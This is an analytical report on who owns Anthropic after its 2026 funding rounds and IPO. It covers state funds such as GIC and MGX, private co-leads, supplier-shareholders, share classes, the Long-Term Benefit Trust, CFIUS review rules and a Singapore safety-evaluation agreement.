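Amodei worried about authoritarian governments, so it matters whether Singapore has one. The table uses the 2025 editions of two indices. Freedom House, an American research group, scores political rights and civil liberties out of 100. Reporters Without Borders, based in Paris, ranks 180 countries by press freedom, where 1 is the freest.

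| Country | Freedom House score | Freedom House category | Press freedom rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 48 | Partly Free | 123 |
| Qatar | 25 | Not Free | 79 |
| United Arab Emirates | 18 | Not Free | 164 |

On the first index Singapore is well ahead of both Gulf states, and the scores have barely moved in years. Its "Partly Free" rating seems about right. Singapore holds real elections and counts the votes honestly, but the People's Action Party has won every election since 1959. In the most recent, in May 2025, it took about two-thirds of the vote and 87 of 97 seats. Ministers can order people to post corrections to online statements the ministers consider false, and party leaders have sued opposition politicians for defamation.

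Singapore ranks behind Qatar on the second index, though few people would call Qatar the freer country. Someone could defend or attack Anthropic's choice of investors by choosing which index to cite.

Both indices also leave out most of what matters about a shareholder. They measure how a government treats people at home, but not whether it would use a stake in a foreign company as leverage or whether its investment fund makes its own decisions. Neither index covers a country's relations with China, which may be the most important factor for an American AI company.

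Singapore is a close security partner of the United States, but Chinese companies use it as a base. Constantin reports that OpenAI and Google have sold advanced AI to Singapore-registered arms of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, whose parent companies are on a Pentagon list. The sales were possible because American export controls don't restrict Singapore. Anthropic refuses such customers wherever they are registered. American technology could therefore reach China through Singapore, as Washington feared it would through the Gulf, but this risk comes from AI companies' customers and has nothing to do with who owns Anthropic's shares.

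### Ordinary investors, or another government

One reason to treat GIC and Temasek as ordinary investors is that their profits help fund Singapore's government. Part of the expected returns on the country's reserves goes into the annual budget, and this contribution is the government's largest single source of revenue, according to IntelliNews' *Singapore’s reserve managers GIC, Temasek, MAS deliver long-term returns* (2026). A government that pays for hospitals this way has a strong reason to want good returns and to let professionals choose the shares. A gain on Anthropic also benefits Singaporeans fairly directly, so Amodei's remark about enriching dictators hardly applies.

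The funds also sometimes answer publicly for their mistakes. Temasek lost $275 million on FTX and cut its senior executives' pay after an internal review. Members of Singapore's parliament question ministers about the funds' returns. Singapore has no counterpart to G42, with its overlapping board.

The counterargument is that soft power does not depend on how a government came to office. Before a funding round, Anthropic could be as tempted to delay criticising an AI rule from Singapore as one from Abu Dhabi. The temptation may even be stronger with Singapore, because GIC was the only state fund to lead a round.

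Some Singaporean politicians also want the funds to do more than earn money. In parliamentary questions about Temasek's reorganisation, which Singapore's Ministry of Finance published as *Temasek Holdings' Planned Restructuring, and Potential Impact on Investment Performance and Returns*, one member asked whether Temasek is ever expected to accept lower returns for strategic or developmental outcomes. Another asked whether the government would give explicit value to "strategic ecosystem building". These questions are not policy, but they show that the purely commercial mandate is debated, and a later government could change it.

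Both cases are right about different dangers. Singapore is a much smaller worry than the Emirates as a state that might overpower democracies or use AI to abuse its own people. But GIC belongs in the same category as MGX if the danger is that a shareholder's wishes slowly affect what Anthropic says and does. Amodei mixed the two worries in his memo because both apply to the Gulf governments. Singapore mainly raises the worry about shareholder influence, and Anthropic has not published an explanation of how it handles that with any state.

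### The October 2026 agreement

On 14 October 2026, Anthropic opened an office in Singapore and signed a memorandum of understanding with the country's Ministry of Digital Development and Information. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, signed it with Chng Kai Fong, the ministry's top civil servant. Singapore, which had led Anthropic's February round through GIC, was now also its partner in testing models for safety.

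The memorandum covers these things, according to Constantin and to Young and Yeo (2026), in *Anthropic works to bring frontier AI models ‘on soil’ in Singapore*:

- technical exchanges with Singapore's safety institutions on evaluating models, testing standards and responding to incidents
- research on how AI affects the economy, using Anthropic's data on what people do with Claude
- responsible adoption by businesses, and use in the public sector

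Anthropic's agreement with Singapore on AI safety evaluation does not mention money. Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of policy for the region, said it gives Singapore no priority access to models before their release. *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety* (Koh, 2026) adds that any organisation can apply to Anthropic's programme offering verified cybersecurity users more access.

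Nothing public links the agreement to GIC's investment. Koh mentions GIC's stake in the same article but draws no connection. The dates also make a link less likely, because Anthropic had worked with Singaporean institutions on safety since 2023, two years before GIC first bought shares in the company. One early project tested Anthropic's models for harmful outputs in English, Mandarin, Malay and Tamil, a useful test that an American company would struggle to run alone.

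Anthropic also signs such agreements with governments that don't appear among its investors. It signed a memorandum with Japan's AI Safety Institute when it opened its Tokyo office, and another with South Korea's science ministry when it opened its Seoul office. A third, with the Australian Government, is a statement of intent without legal effect. Anthropic's lists of Series G and Series H investors include no sovereign wealth fund from any of these countries. The company enters countries in the region by opening an office and signing a safety agreement.

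Singapore makes similar deals with other AI companies. In June 2026 it agreed with Microsoft to explore safety tests for frontier models (Lee, 2026, *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI*). OpenAI's agreement with the same ministry was much bigger. It came with more than S$300 million from OpenAI and an applied AI lab (Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information, *OpenAI launches Applied AI Lab in Singapore*). This comparison is harder to interpret than the one with Tokyo and Seoul, because Temasek also owns OpenAI shares.

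The office has an obvious commercial explanation. Singapore ranks second of 121 countries in Claude use relative to population, at nearly six times what its size would predict. More than 1,500 officers at the government's technology agency write software with Claude Code. Ang (2026), in *Anthropic will open its Singapore office in October*, quotes Anthropic's international managing director calling the office "a natural next step" given that demand. The 12 jobs advertised at the opening were in areas like sales, marketing and finance, and the company had no plans yet for research there.

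Mann said at the launch that Anthropic was working as quickly as it could to bring its frontier models "on soil" in Singapore, but he gave no date. This remark may matter more than the memorandum. He presumably meant running Claude on computers inside the country, so that banks and government agencies can use it without sending their data abroad. That would put copies of Anthropic's best models on hardware under Singaporean law. In July 2025, Anthropic's spokesperson had told WIRED that the supply chain for frontier models should be on American soil.

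This doesn't break any commitment in the memo, which only ruled out data centres in the Middle East. Running a finished model also takes far less hardware than training one, and American cloud companies have operated data centres in Singapore for years, so Anthropic may only be adding its newest models to an existing service. Customer demand would be enough to explain the plan. Still, hosting the models is worth more to Singapore than a promise of technical exchanges, and it is the kind of benefit Amodei expected Gulf investors to want along with their shares. Singapore and Abu Dhabi own about the same amount of the company, so if Anthropic would do this for Singapore and not for Abu Dhabi, the reason has to be that it trusts Singapore's government more.

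The safety testing raises a different problem even if the investment had no influence on the agreement, because Singapore's government now helps to evaluate models from a company in which it has a large financial interest. If its testers found something alarming in Claude and Anthropic's shares fell by 10%, GIC would lose about $1.5 billion at the offering price. The testers don't work for GIC and may never think about its portfolio, and the loss would be small next to the reserves. But people would still wonder about GIC's stake if Singapore's institute published a bad result, while Britain's AI Security Institute doesn't face questions about a stake of that size.

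The simplest remedy would be to publish the results in full, so that outsiders could check whether the testers had been lenient. But Constantin notes that what evaluators may publish is unsettled, and that Reuters reported the day before the signing that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking control over reviewers.

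## Coatue, the private co-leads and the other investors

Five of the seven leads and co-leads in Series G were private firms. Coatue led the round with GIC. D. E. Shaw Ventures, Dragoneer, Founders Fund and ICONIQ co-led it with MGX. The private firms are worth comparing with the state funds because private shareholders can also have interests that conflict with Anthropic's public purpose. At least three of these firms also manage money for governments or senior government figures, so private and state money are harder to separate than they appear in the list of investors.

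### Coatue

Philippe Laffont founded Coatue in New York in 1999. It runs hedge funds and buys shares in private companies, mostly in technology. Sourcery's *Thomas Laffont, Coatue* says Coatue manages roughly $70 billion, about $30 billion of it in private companies. NeuronFeed's *Coatue Management* gives a total of $40.8 billion, which may be an older figure.

Philippe Laffont says Coatue first invested in Anthropic in 2025. Anthropic (2025) named the firm as a significant investor in Series F that September, and five months later Coatue co-led Series G. If it put in the $1.5 billion that Stock News expected, its Series G shares were worth about $5.7 billion at the close of Anthropic's first day of trading, by the method used above for MGX.

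*Our Partnership with Anthropic*, by Thomas Laffont (Philippe's brother), Swisher and colleagues, gives Coatue's reasons for investing. It compares Anthropic with the large cloud providers, which were growing 1.6-fold a year on average when their run-rate revenue was about $14 billion, while Anthropic had grown about 14-fold. Coatue expected Anthropic to become one of the few companies each decade that can reach a value of a trillion dollars, and Anthropic reached that value nine months later. The firm disclosed that it may benefit from greater public interest in companies it owns, so the article is partly advertising.

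It never mentions safety. It praises Anthropic because Claude is helping to build the next Claude, and ICONIQ's *Deepening our Partnership with Anthropic* makes much the same point, though it also says a good deal about responsibility. Many safety researchers regard AI that speeds up its own development as one of the main dangers, because people would have less time to find and fix the faults in each model. An investor who paid for that acceleration would presumably be unhappy if Anthropic slowed down. This pressure comes from wanting a return, so a New York hedge fund is as likely to apply it as Abu Dhabi is.

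### The four private co-leads

The table shows how Anthropic ranked the private firms in its announcements of three successive rounds.

| Firm | Series F | Series G | Series H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coatue | Significant investor | Lead | Co-lead |
| D. E. Shaw Ventures | Not named | Co-lead | Significant investor |
| Dragoneer | Not named | Co-lead | Lead |
| Founders Fund | Not named | Co-lead | Not named |
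| ICONIQ | Lead | Co-lead | Co-lead |

ICONIQ is the best documented of the four co-leads. It started in 2011 as an adviser to very rich people and now manages more than $80 billion, according to OODA Loop's *Iconiq set to lead $5bn funding round for AI start-up Anthropic*. It has managed money for Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Microsoft's Satya Nadella, according to Telecomlive's *Iconiq, go-to wealth adviser for tech’s elite, is putting billions into AI*. 金融界's *造富盛宴临近兑现* (2026), a Chinese news report based on unnamed sources, says that ICONIQ has invested more than $6 billion in Anthropic, its largest deal, and that the stake was worth about $17 billion at the Series H valuation. That is nearly 1.8% of the company. The IPO would have diluted it to about 1.6%, still more than GIC or MGX seems to own.

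Dragoneer is a San Francisco firm that buys listed and private shares. It has described its clients as endowments, foundations, sovereign wealth funds and family offices, which each manage one family's wealth. It rose from co-lead in February to one of four leads in May.

D. E. Shaw Ventures moved down a rank in Series H, but that round was more than twice as large as Series G, and the bar for a title was probably higher. The firm belongs to the D. E. Shaw group, a hedge fund firm founded by a computer scientist in 1988 and known for trading with mathematical models. Most of the group's money comes from institutions.

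Founders Fund is the venture firm of Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and the data company Palantir. An unusually large part of the money it invests comes from its own people. Anthropic didn't list it among the Series H investors, so it may not have invested in that round. But the list is incomplete, because Qatar's fund bought shares in the round and isn't on it.

### Owning shares in rivals

At least five of the seven leads and co-leads have also invested in OpenAI, Anthropic's closest competitor. NeuronFeed lists OpenAI among Coatue's holdings, and KSL's *Factbox-From Amazon to Google, the deep-pocketed investors in Anthropic* lists it among ICONIQ's. The New York Times reported in August 2025 that Dragoneer had put $2.8 billion into OpenAI. Founders Fund owns parts of OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, according to TBPN Digest's *Anthropic closes $30B round at $350B valuation* (2026), and MGX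 has stakes in the same three companies. Among the other Series G investors, Temasek owns OpenAI shares, and Microsoft owns about a quarter of OpenAI.

Venture firms used to avoid investing in competing companies. A traditional venture investor sits on a start-up's board, sees its plans and accounts, and helps it hire people and find customers. If the investor also owns part of a competitor, the founders can't be sure that the investor will keep their plans private or send them the best engineers. Sequoia Capital took this rule seriously enough that in 2020 it gave up its stake in Finix, a payments start-up that competed with Stripe, another Sequoia investment, and let Finix keep the $21 million Sequoia had invested.

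Six years later Sequoia, an early backer of OpenAI, bought its first Anthropic shares. 金融界 reports that Sequoia has invested $3 billion for about 1% of the company. That percentage looks a little high, since $3 billion bought only 0.79% at the Series G valuation. Sequoia did not co-lead the February round but was one of the four leads in May.

The economics of a late investment explain most of the change. Take an investor with $1 billion who thinks that one of two AI developers will grow tenfold and the other will fail, but can't tell which:

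- Putting everything into one developer gives an even chance of $10 billion or nothing.
- Putting half into each gives $5 billion either way.

The average result is the same, but the second choice has no risk. In reality both developers could fail, so the protection is incomplete, but it still matters a lot to a fund that has to answer to clients. Backing a rival also tends to be less of a betrayal for a late investor. Spark Capital, which invested in 2023, is apparently the only venture firm with a seat on Anthropic's board, according to 金融界. Most of the others own one or two percent at most, and their relationship with the company is much like that of a shareholder in a listed company.

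Some conflicts of interest remain, because large private investors often see financial information that the public doesn't. A fund that sees two developers' accounts could work out which of them is short of chips or about to cut its prices, and even a scrupulous partner can't forget one company's figures while advising the other. OpenAI was evidently worried about this, as its chief executive, Sam Altman, said under oath that investors with access to its confidential information would lose that access if they made non-passive investments in competitors. This restriction is narrower than the old rule because it allows the investment but limits access to information.

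The state funds are therefore not unusual in backing both Anthropic and OpenAI. Coatue and ICONIQ have done the same, so any objection to MGX based on its stake in OpenAI applies to them too. MGX differs from them in that its government is interested in surveillance and data centres.

### Suppliers and lenders as shareholders

Microsoft and NVIDIA bought shares in Anthropic, which is also their customer. Their commitment of up to $15 billion came alongside Anthropic's $30 billion order for Azure capacity. Azure relies heavily on NVIDIA's chips, so some of NVIDIA's investment could return to it through Anthropic's payments to Microsoft and Microsoft's chip purchases.

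Investors have worried about such "circular" deals because a supplier can make demand for its products look stronger by paying its customers to buy them. In this case the investment would cover at most half of the Azure bill. Anthropic's run-rate revenue had passed $47 billion by May 2026, so it had plenty of income from customers who were not its shareholders. The arrangement would look worse in a slump, when Microsoft could lose a large customer and much of the value of its Anthropic shares at once.

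Three more suppliers, the memory-chip makers Micron, Samsung and SK hynix, invested in Series H. Seven technology companies, including Microsoft and NVIDIA, then bought the $26 billion of shares that Anthropic sold privately alongside its IPO. Some of these purchases are closely tied to Anthropic's orders, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026). The chipmaker AMD had agreed to buy up to $5 billion of shares as its chips reached certain stages of delivery and use. Broadcom sells Anthropic computing equipment, offers it financing to help pay the rent on that equipment, and bought about $1 billion of its shares.

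These new shares carry no vote on general matters, but suppliers can still have power over Anthropic through their contracts, which set when it can draw on financing and what happens if it fails to pay its rent. Zinner notes that having such rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. Still, a supplier that can hold back chips is in a much stronger position than a fund that owns 1% of the shares and can only complain or sell.

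Singapore's GIC may now be both an investor in Anthropic and a partner in its AI supply chain. In August 2026 Anthropic formed a partnership with GIC and Macquarie Asset Management to build data centres, according to 金融界. This goes further than GIC's other ties to the company, such as using Claude in its own offices. In his memo, Amodei kept money and the AI supply chain apart, and GIC's investment is no longer "purely financial" in the memo's sense. The partnership doesn't break the memo's commitments, which concern the Gulf, and the risk depends heavily on the data centres' location and the terms. If GIC is mainly financing buildings on American soil, American courts would settle any dispute, and GIC could not easily take the chips.

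The banks on the list also have several roles. JPMorganChase invested partly through its Security and Resiliency Initiative, a ten-year programme announced in October 2025 to finance industries the bank considers important to American security. The programme includes up to $10 billion for buying shares in companies. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley were also among the banks that gave Anthropic a $2.5 billion credit line in May 2025, and all three worked on its IPO, according to MoneyWeek's *Anthropic kicks off its IPO process*. A bank that helps to price an IPO while its funds own the shares has some reason to favour a high price. The conflict is fairly mild here because different divisions do the two jobs and the bank has to keep dealing with the customers who buy the shares.

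### Thiel and the Trump administration

Thiel, whose Founders Fund co-led the round, is a strange shareholder for Anthropic. He supported Donald Trump in 2016 and later paid for much of JD Vance's Senate campaign. In lectures in 2025 he compared people who want to halt technological progress to the Antichrist, and gave Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, as an example. That October, four months before the round, Trump's AI adviser David Sacks, an old PayPal colleague of Thiel's, accused Anthropic of using fear to get regulation that would suit it.

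The simplest explanation is that Founders Fund expected to make money. Its investment doesn't seem to have won Anthropic any goodwill in Washington. On 27 February 2026, fifteen days after the announcement, Amodei wrote a message to staff about the company's dispute with the Department of Defense. In it he said the administration disliked Anthropic because "we haven't donated to Trump", whereas OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had. Newcomer's *Anthropic’s Poorly Timed Truth-Telling* described the message as accurate but badly timed. Amodei apologised after it leaked.

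Another firm close to the administration, 1789 Capital, is missing from the list. Reuters' *Trump-linked venture fund 1789 Capital tops US$1 billion in assets* (2025) describes it as a firm that set out to combine investing with conservative values and grew quickly after Donald Trump Jr. became a partner in November 2024. According to an unconfirmed story, 1789 declined to join Series G. If it is true, Anthropic may have lost one investor because of politics, though the round was oversubscribed.

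Private American investors can have political interests too. One who needs the administration's favour could urge Anthropic to soften its position on regulation or military use, and might have more success than a foreign fund because Anthropic's staff would be less suspicious of the request.

### State money under other names

Founders Fund raised $6 billion for its latest fund for later-stage companies. According to Bloomberg's *Thiel’s Founders Fund Raises $6 Billion in Its Largest-Ever Haul* (2026), $4.5 billion of this came from limited partners, including sovereign wealth funds, and the rest from Thiel and others at the firm. Suppose that sovereign wealth funds supplied $1.5 billion of the $6 billion, and that Founders Fund spent $600 million of the fund on Anthropic shares:

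- The governments supplied a quarter of the fund, so $150 million of the Anthropic investment is theirs.
- At the Series G valuation, that is about 0.04% of the company.
- The only name on Anthropic's list is Founders Fund.

Bloomberg reported the $6 billion fund eleven weeks after Series G, so Founders Fund may have bought its February shares with money from the previous fund, which raised $4.6 billion. However, daily.dev's *Founders Fund nears $6 billion close for latest growth fund, sources say* mentions the Anthropic investment in connection with the newer fund.

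Each such interest is small, but together they could be substantial. If the private funds in Series G supplied $15 billion, and a tenth of that belonged to sovereign wealth funds, the sovereign share would be $1.5 billion, as much as GIC was expected to invest and more than the press expected from MGX. Nobody outside the funds knows whether the actual share is higher or lower than a tenth.

ICONIQ connects Anthropic to the Gulf in two ways. Bloomberg's *Secretive Wealth Manager to A-Listers Is Betting Billions on AI* (2026) reported that ICONIQ had organised the 2025 trip on which Amodei and other executives met the Qatar Investment Authority and MGX. This was probably the October tour on which Amodei met MGX's chief executive. Bloomberg also reported that high-ranking government figures in the Middle East and Asia had trusted ICONIQ with their private wealth for over ten years.

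The firm that led Series F had Gulf, or at least Middle Eastern, officials among its clients and helped bring Gulf funds into the later rounds. It may have wanted to please both sides. Such introductions by a large investor are not improper, but they make the division between private American money and Gulf money look rather artificial.

Some of those officials may also have their own money in Anthropic through ICONIQ, whose funds own Anthropic shares. ICONIQ discloses that people it advises may become limited partners in its funds, but there is no public record of whether any minister or prince has invested this way. Such an investment would ordinarily count as personal money, not state money, though in a monarchy the difference can be slight. Personal wealth is also harder to trace than a sovereign fund's investments, because sovereign funds issue press releases.

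For someone who objects to enriching autocrats, an unnamed interest is as bad as a named one, and secrecy makes it worse. It is usually less serious for someone worried about influence, because the fund's manager deals with Anthropic, and a limited partner normally can't give the company instructions or offer it money in the next round. Even a limited partner's objections may have little effect. Le Fil IA's *Comment Notable Capital, GIC et Baillie Gifford ont massivement misé sur Anthropic* (2026) reports that several investors in the venture firm Notable Capital had doubts about its large purchase of Anthropic shares in early 2025, and Notable bought them anyway.

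The exception is a client so large that the manager can't risk losing it. If a government supplied a fifth of a firm's capital, the firm might raise that government's concerns with Anthropic without mentioning where they came from. Anthropic couldn't then recognise the government's soft power, so Amodei's plan to refuse improper requests would be of little use. No evidence suggests that this has happened, but outsiders would find it very hard to detect.

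Baillie Gifford, a Scottish asset manager, put $1.5 billion into Anthropic over three rounds, according to Le Fil IA. Part of its holding sits in investment trusts, which are London-listed companies whose shares anyone can buy. Unlike venture and hedge funds, these trusts have a duty to tell the public what they own. In June 2026 MoneyWeek reported that Anthropic made up 7.5% of the assets of one Baillie Gifford trust, 7.3% of another and 2.6% of a third.

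After Anthropic's listing, more of the stakes in the company should become visible from early 2027, because large investment managers in the United States have to report their holdings of listed American shares every quarter. But those reports name the managers, not their clients. Anthropic may know more if it asked the funds where their money came from before selling them shares, as the FTX estate asked its buyers. It has not published any such answers.

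## What influence these shareholders have

GIC and MGX each own between 1% and 1.4% of Anthropic, by the estimates above. The sizes of the Qatari and Temasek stakes are unknown. A shareholder with 1% has little formal say in most companies and even less in Anthropic, where a trust and the founders control the board.

### What a Series G share carried

The Series G investors bought preferred shares. Before the IPO, preferred shareholders with voting rights together elected one of Anthropic's seven directors, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong that analyzes the company's charter. The IPO replaced that arrangement, as the table shows.

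| Who elects the directors | Before the IPO | After the IPO |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | 4 | 4 |
| Common shareholders | 2 | |
| Preferred shareholders with votes | 1 | |
| All voting shareholders, with the founders holding a majority | | 3 |

No director on Anthropic's pre-IPO board came from a state fund. Yasmin Razavi of the venture firm Spark Capital held the investors' seat, and the common shareholders had elected Dario and Daniela Amodei.

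According to Zinner, the trust has had its right to four board seats since February 2026, the month of Series G. A company usually has to amend its charter to create a new series of preferred shares, so Anthropic may have made both changes at once. Either way, the investors in that round could not elect a majority of the board, even if they all voted together.

Earlier versions of the charter gave the investors' director a little more power than a single vote, because certain decisions needed the approval of either that director or 61% of the board. The trust's four directors made up only 57% of the seven-member board, so they needed the investors' director or one of the Amodeis to pass such a decision. As loops points out, the list of decisions was in an investors' rights agreement that was still private in early October 2026, and the charter of September 2026 had dropped the rule. The rule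 had protected investors as a group, but a fund with 1% of the company had only a small part in choosing the director.

*Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic filed an investors' rights agreement with its registration statement. Any rights to information are most likely in that agreement. Any private access to Anthropic's accounts mattered much less after the listing, because a listed company has to publish them. Observer seats are harder to rule out than board seats, because companies rarely announce observers.

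The investors also had one last chance to use their votes before the IPO, when Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve a new structure that would give its founders control of most corporate matters (The Information, *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*). The structure took effect, so enough of them must have agreed. How GIC or MGX voted is not public, but both stood to make many billions from the listing and had little reason to fight over votes they were hardly using.

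### Five kinds of share

Anthropic now has five classes of common stock. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before trading began, describes them as follows.

| Class | Who holds it | Share of profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, earlier investors, founders | Yes | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, unless the law requires one |
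| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | No | Elects a majority of the board |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Only on certain limited matters |

The founders' single share decides any general vote by itself, including the election of the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose. Anthropic warned buyers that Class A holders generally can't affect the result "regardless of how they vote", in a passage quoted by Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Issuing more stock doesn't dilute the founders' share either. (Founder control is common in technology. Nearly half of the technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock.)

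Amazon, Google and a charitable fund that Anthropic set up own about a third of the company in Class N shares, so Class A is at most two-thirds of it. If GIC's 1% of the company is in ordinary Class A shares, it owns about 1.5% of that class. Multiplying this by 49.9% gives GIC roughly 0.75% of the general vote. MGX would have about 1% of that vote if it owned 1.4% of the company. Even if the four state funds together owned 4% of Anthropic, which is a generous guess, they would have only about 3% of the general vote, while the founders would hold a majority.

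Each co-founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares, or 1.3% of the company. That is more than GIC owns and about the same as MGX. These shares bring the founders' combined share of the general vote to around 57%.

A small shareholder's vote could matter in two situations. The first would require a serious quarrel among the founders. If most of them can't agree on how to use their share of the votes, it is divided in the same proportions as the public's Class A votes, which would double the weight of a fund like GIC. The second may be decades away. The founders lose their share after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven still at the company, and public shareholders would then choose three directors, still a minority of the board.

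### The trust

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is the stronger barrier to investor influence, because its right to elect a majority of the board has no end date. It has places for five trustees, who serve renewable one-year terms and choose new trustees by majority vote, with no vote for shareholders. The four in office when Anthropic filed for its IPO were Neil "Buddy" Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, Richard Fontaine of the Center for a New American Security, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. Trustees can't hold Anthropic stock directly, so they don't gain personally from pleasing a large investor.

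The trust also has a right to advance notice of certain actions, including, according to loops, the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of a majority of the company's shares. This gives the trust time to act through its directors if it objects. The notice requirement also covers the most serious thing a hostile government could want from Anthropic, a copy of Claude.

Anthropic explained in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. Under the new structure, as Mowshowitz reads the October filing, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. A coalition against it would therefore no longer obviously include a foreign fund. The employees' shares are also hard to buy up, because a holder who joins a competitor loses them.

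Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. That may be a serious weakness if the danger is a founder who wants to move too fast. It matters much less if the danger is pressure from the state funds, since experienced outsiders with no money at stake are reasonably well suited to noticing when a government wants favours.

### Amazon, Google and the 5% line

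Amazon and Google own far more of Anthropic than any state fund does. The preliminary filing projected stakes of 14.7% for Amazon and 13.7% for Google, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). The final prospectus lists 14.6% and 13.4%. Those figures exclude the extra shares that the banks had an option to buy, and Anthropic (2026) confirmed that the banks bought all of them. Together, Amazon and Google own roughly 20 times as much as MGX.

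All of those shares are in Class N, so Amazon and Google have no general vote. If they sell to an unrelated buyer, the shares generally convert to Class A and gain a general vote. Under Google's latest purchase agreement, if the purchase would have taken its ownership above a set level, Google would have received fewer shares and lent the rest of the money. Rijo reports a 12% cap on Amazon's stake, which is hard to reconcile with the 14.6% figure unless the contract measures ownership differently.

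Cloud companies and Broadcom have power over Anthropic through their business with it. About 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through the marketplaces of cloud companies, which bill the customers and pass on the money after taking fees. Anthropic described Amazon, Google and Microsoft as its investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors. Broadcom, which leases chips to Anthropic, has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes in place of cash rent, at 9% interest, or 13% on notes issued while Anthropic is in breach. If the full $42 billion were issued at the higher rate, Anthropic would owe almost $1.7 billion more in interest a year, a penalty that a holder of 1% of the shares cannot impose.

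State funds that own 1% also fall below the main disclosure threshold. A US company that goes public has to list each holder of more than 5% of any class of its voting shares. GIC holds about 1.5% of Class A and MGX about 2%, so neither should appear on that list. They are known to be shareholders because they and Anthropic chose to announce it.

A listing gives small holders one new legal right. Delaware lets shareholders of a public benefit corporation sue if the directors fail to balance profit against the company's public purpose. While the company is private, the plaintiffs need at least 2% of the shares, which neither GIC nor MGX seems to have had alone. Once it is listed, $2 million of shares is enough. GIC could now sue on these grounds, but so could thousands of other investors, including any who think Anthropic is too close to foreign governments.

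### When Washington can review a stake

The US government has its own means of limiting foreign shareholders. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, CFIUS, is a group of government departments chaired by the Treasury. It can impose conditions on a foreign investment that threatens national security, and the president can block or reverse one. Its powers over minority stakes come mostly from a 2018 law, and they depend much more on an investor's rights than on the number of shares. For a fund like MGX or GIC, the rules work through these steps:

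1. The committee asks if the investor is foreign. All four state funds are.
2. It asks if the investor could control the company, meaning decide important matters, whether or not it ever does so. A purchase that leaves an investor with 10% or less of the votes doesn't count as control if the investor is purely passive.
3. If there is no control, it asks if the company develops critical technology, works with critical infrastructure or holds sensitive personal data about Americans. Anthropic very probably meets at least one of these tests. It has a great deal of private information about its users, and it has built models for US national-security agencies.
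4. It then looks for any one of three rights: a seat on the board, an observer's seat or the power to nominate someone to either; access to technical information that isn't public; or a part in important decisions about the technology, infrastructure or data, other than by voting shares. With one of these, the committee can review a stake of any size. Without them it can't.

Filing is usually voluntary, but a state-backed investor must file if it acquires at least 25% of the votes in a sensitive company and a foreign government holds at least 49% of the votes in the investor. A quarter of Anthropic would have cost $95 billion at the Series G valuation, more than three times the size of the round. A smaller investment can also require a filing if it gives the investor control or one of the three rights, and the company would need an export licence to share technology it makes with the investor.

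This last rule might have affected Anthropic more if the Biden administration's diffusion rule had survived. Besides capping chip exports, that rule would have put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control. (A model's weights are the numbers that it learns in training, and anyone who has them can run it.)

A fund can avoid review by buying shares and nothing else. Financial information doesn't count as technical information, so MGX could have seen Anthropic's accounts every quarter without giving the committee grounds for review. The rules also permit the overlap between the boards of MGX and G42, provided that MGX's directors receive information about revenue and not about how Claude works. Limited partners are similarly exempt when an American manager makes the decisions.

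The boundary is close to what Amodei meant by a "purely financial" investment. A fund that asked for an observer's seat would have exposed itself to a government review, possibly lasting months, while other investors were trying to get into the round. Even a fund that very much wanted the seat might not have asked for it, which makes it harder to credit Anthropic with keeping the Gulf funds at a distance.

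A passive stake can come back within the rules if Anthropic later gives the shareholder technical access, which would count as a new transaction. This could most plausibly happen through GIC's data-centre partnership with Anthropic, since a partner in building a data centre may learn things about the equipment that a shareholder wouldn't. If GIC only provides money for buildings, this may never become an issue.

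### The fast track

Recent American policy has been friendly to this sort of investor. President Trump's *America First Investment Policy*, a memorandum of February 2025, promised a faster process for investors from allied and partner countries investing in advanced American technology, provided they keep their distance from adversaries, above all China. It also welcomed passive stakes from every foreign country. In May 2025 the Treasury announced plans for a "Known Investor" portal to let the committee collect information about regular investors before they had a deal to review.

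The memorandum did not name the countries that would qualify. Singapore, Qatar and the Emirates are obvious candidates, and G42's exit from Chinese hardware is the kind of conduct the memorandum rewards. None of the three has been on the older, more generous list of "excepted" states, under which some investors from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom are exempt from parts of the rules.

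The fast track probably made little difference to Series G, because it shortens a review that passive shareholders don't go through. It would matter more if MGX wanted a board seat, or if a state fund wanted 10% of a smaller AI company.

No review of the round by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States is publicly known. One could have taken place without becoming public, because the law requires the committee to keep filings confidential and companies often don't mention them. The committee can also look into a completed deal that nobody reported to it. Still, the most likely explanation is that the state funds bought passive stakes and did not have to file.

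### The dispute with the Pentagon

Within weeks of the Series G announcement, the Pentagon designated Anthropic itself a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The government's main argument concerned Anthropic's own power over its models. It said a supplier willing to restrict how the armed forces use its product might change or disable that product at a bad moment.

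Foreign ownership does not seem to have been among the grounds. This is a little surprising, because Anthropic had just taken money from Abu Dhabi, Qatar and Singapore, and a department looking for reasons to distrust it could have cited those investors. The Pentagon even has a separate procedure for assessing foreign ownership, control or influence when a contractor needs access to classified information.

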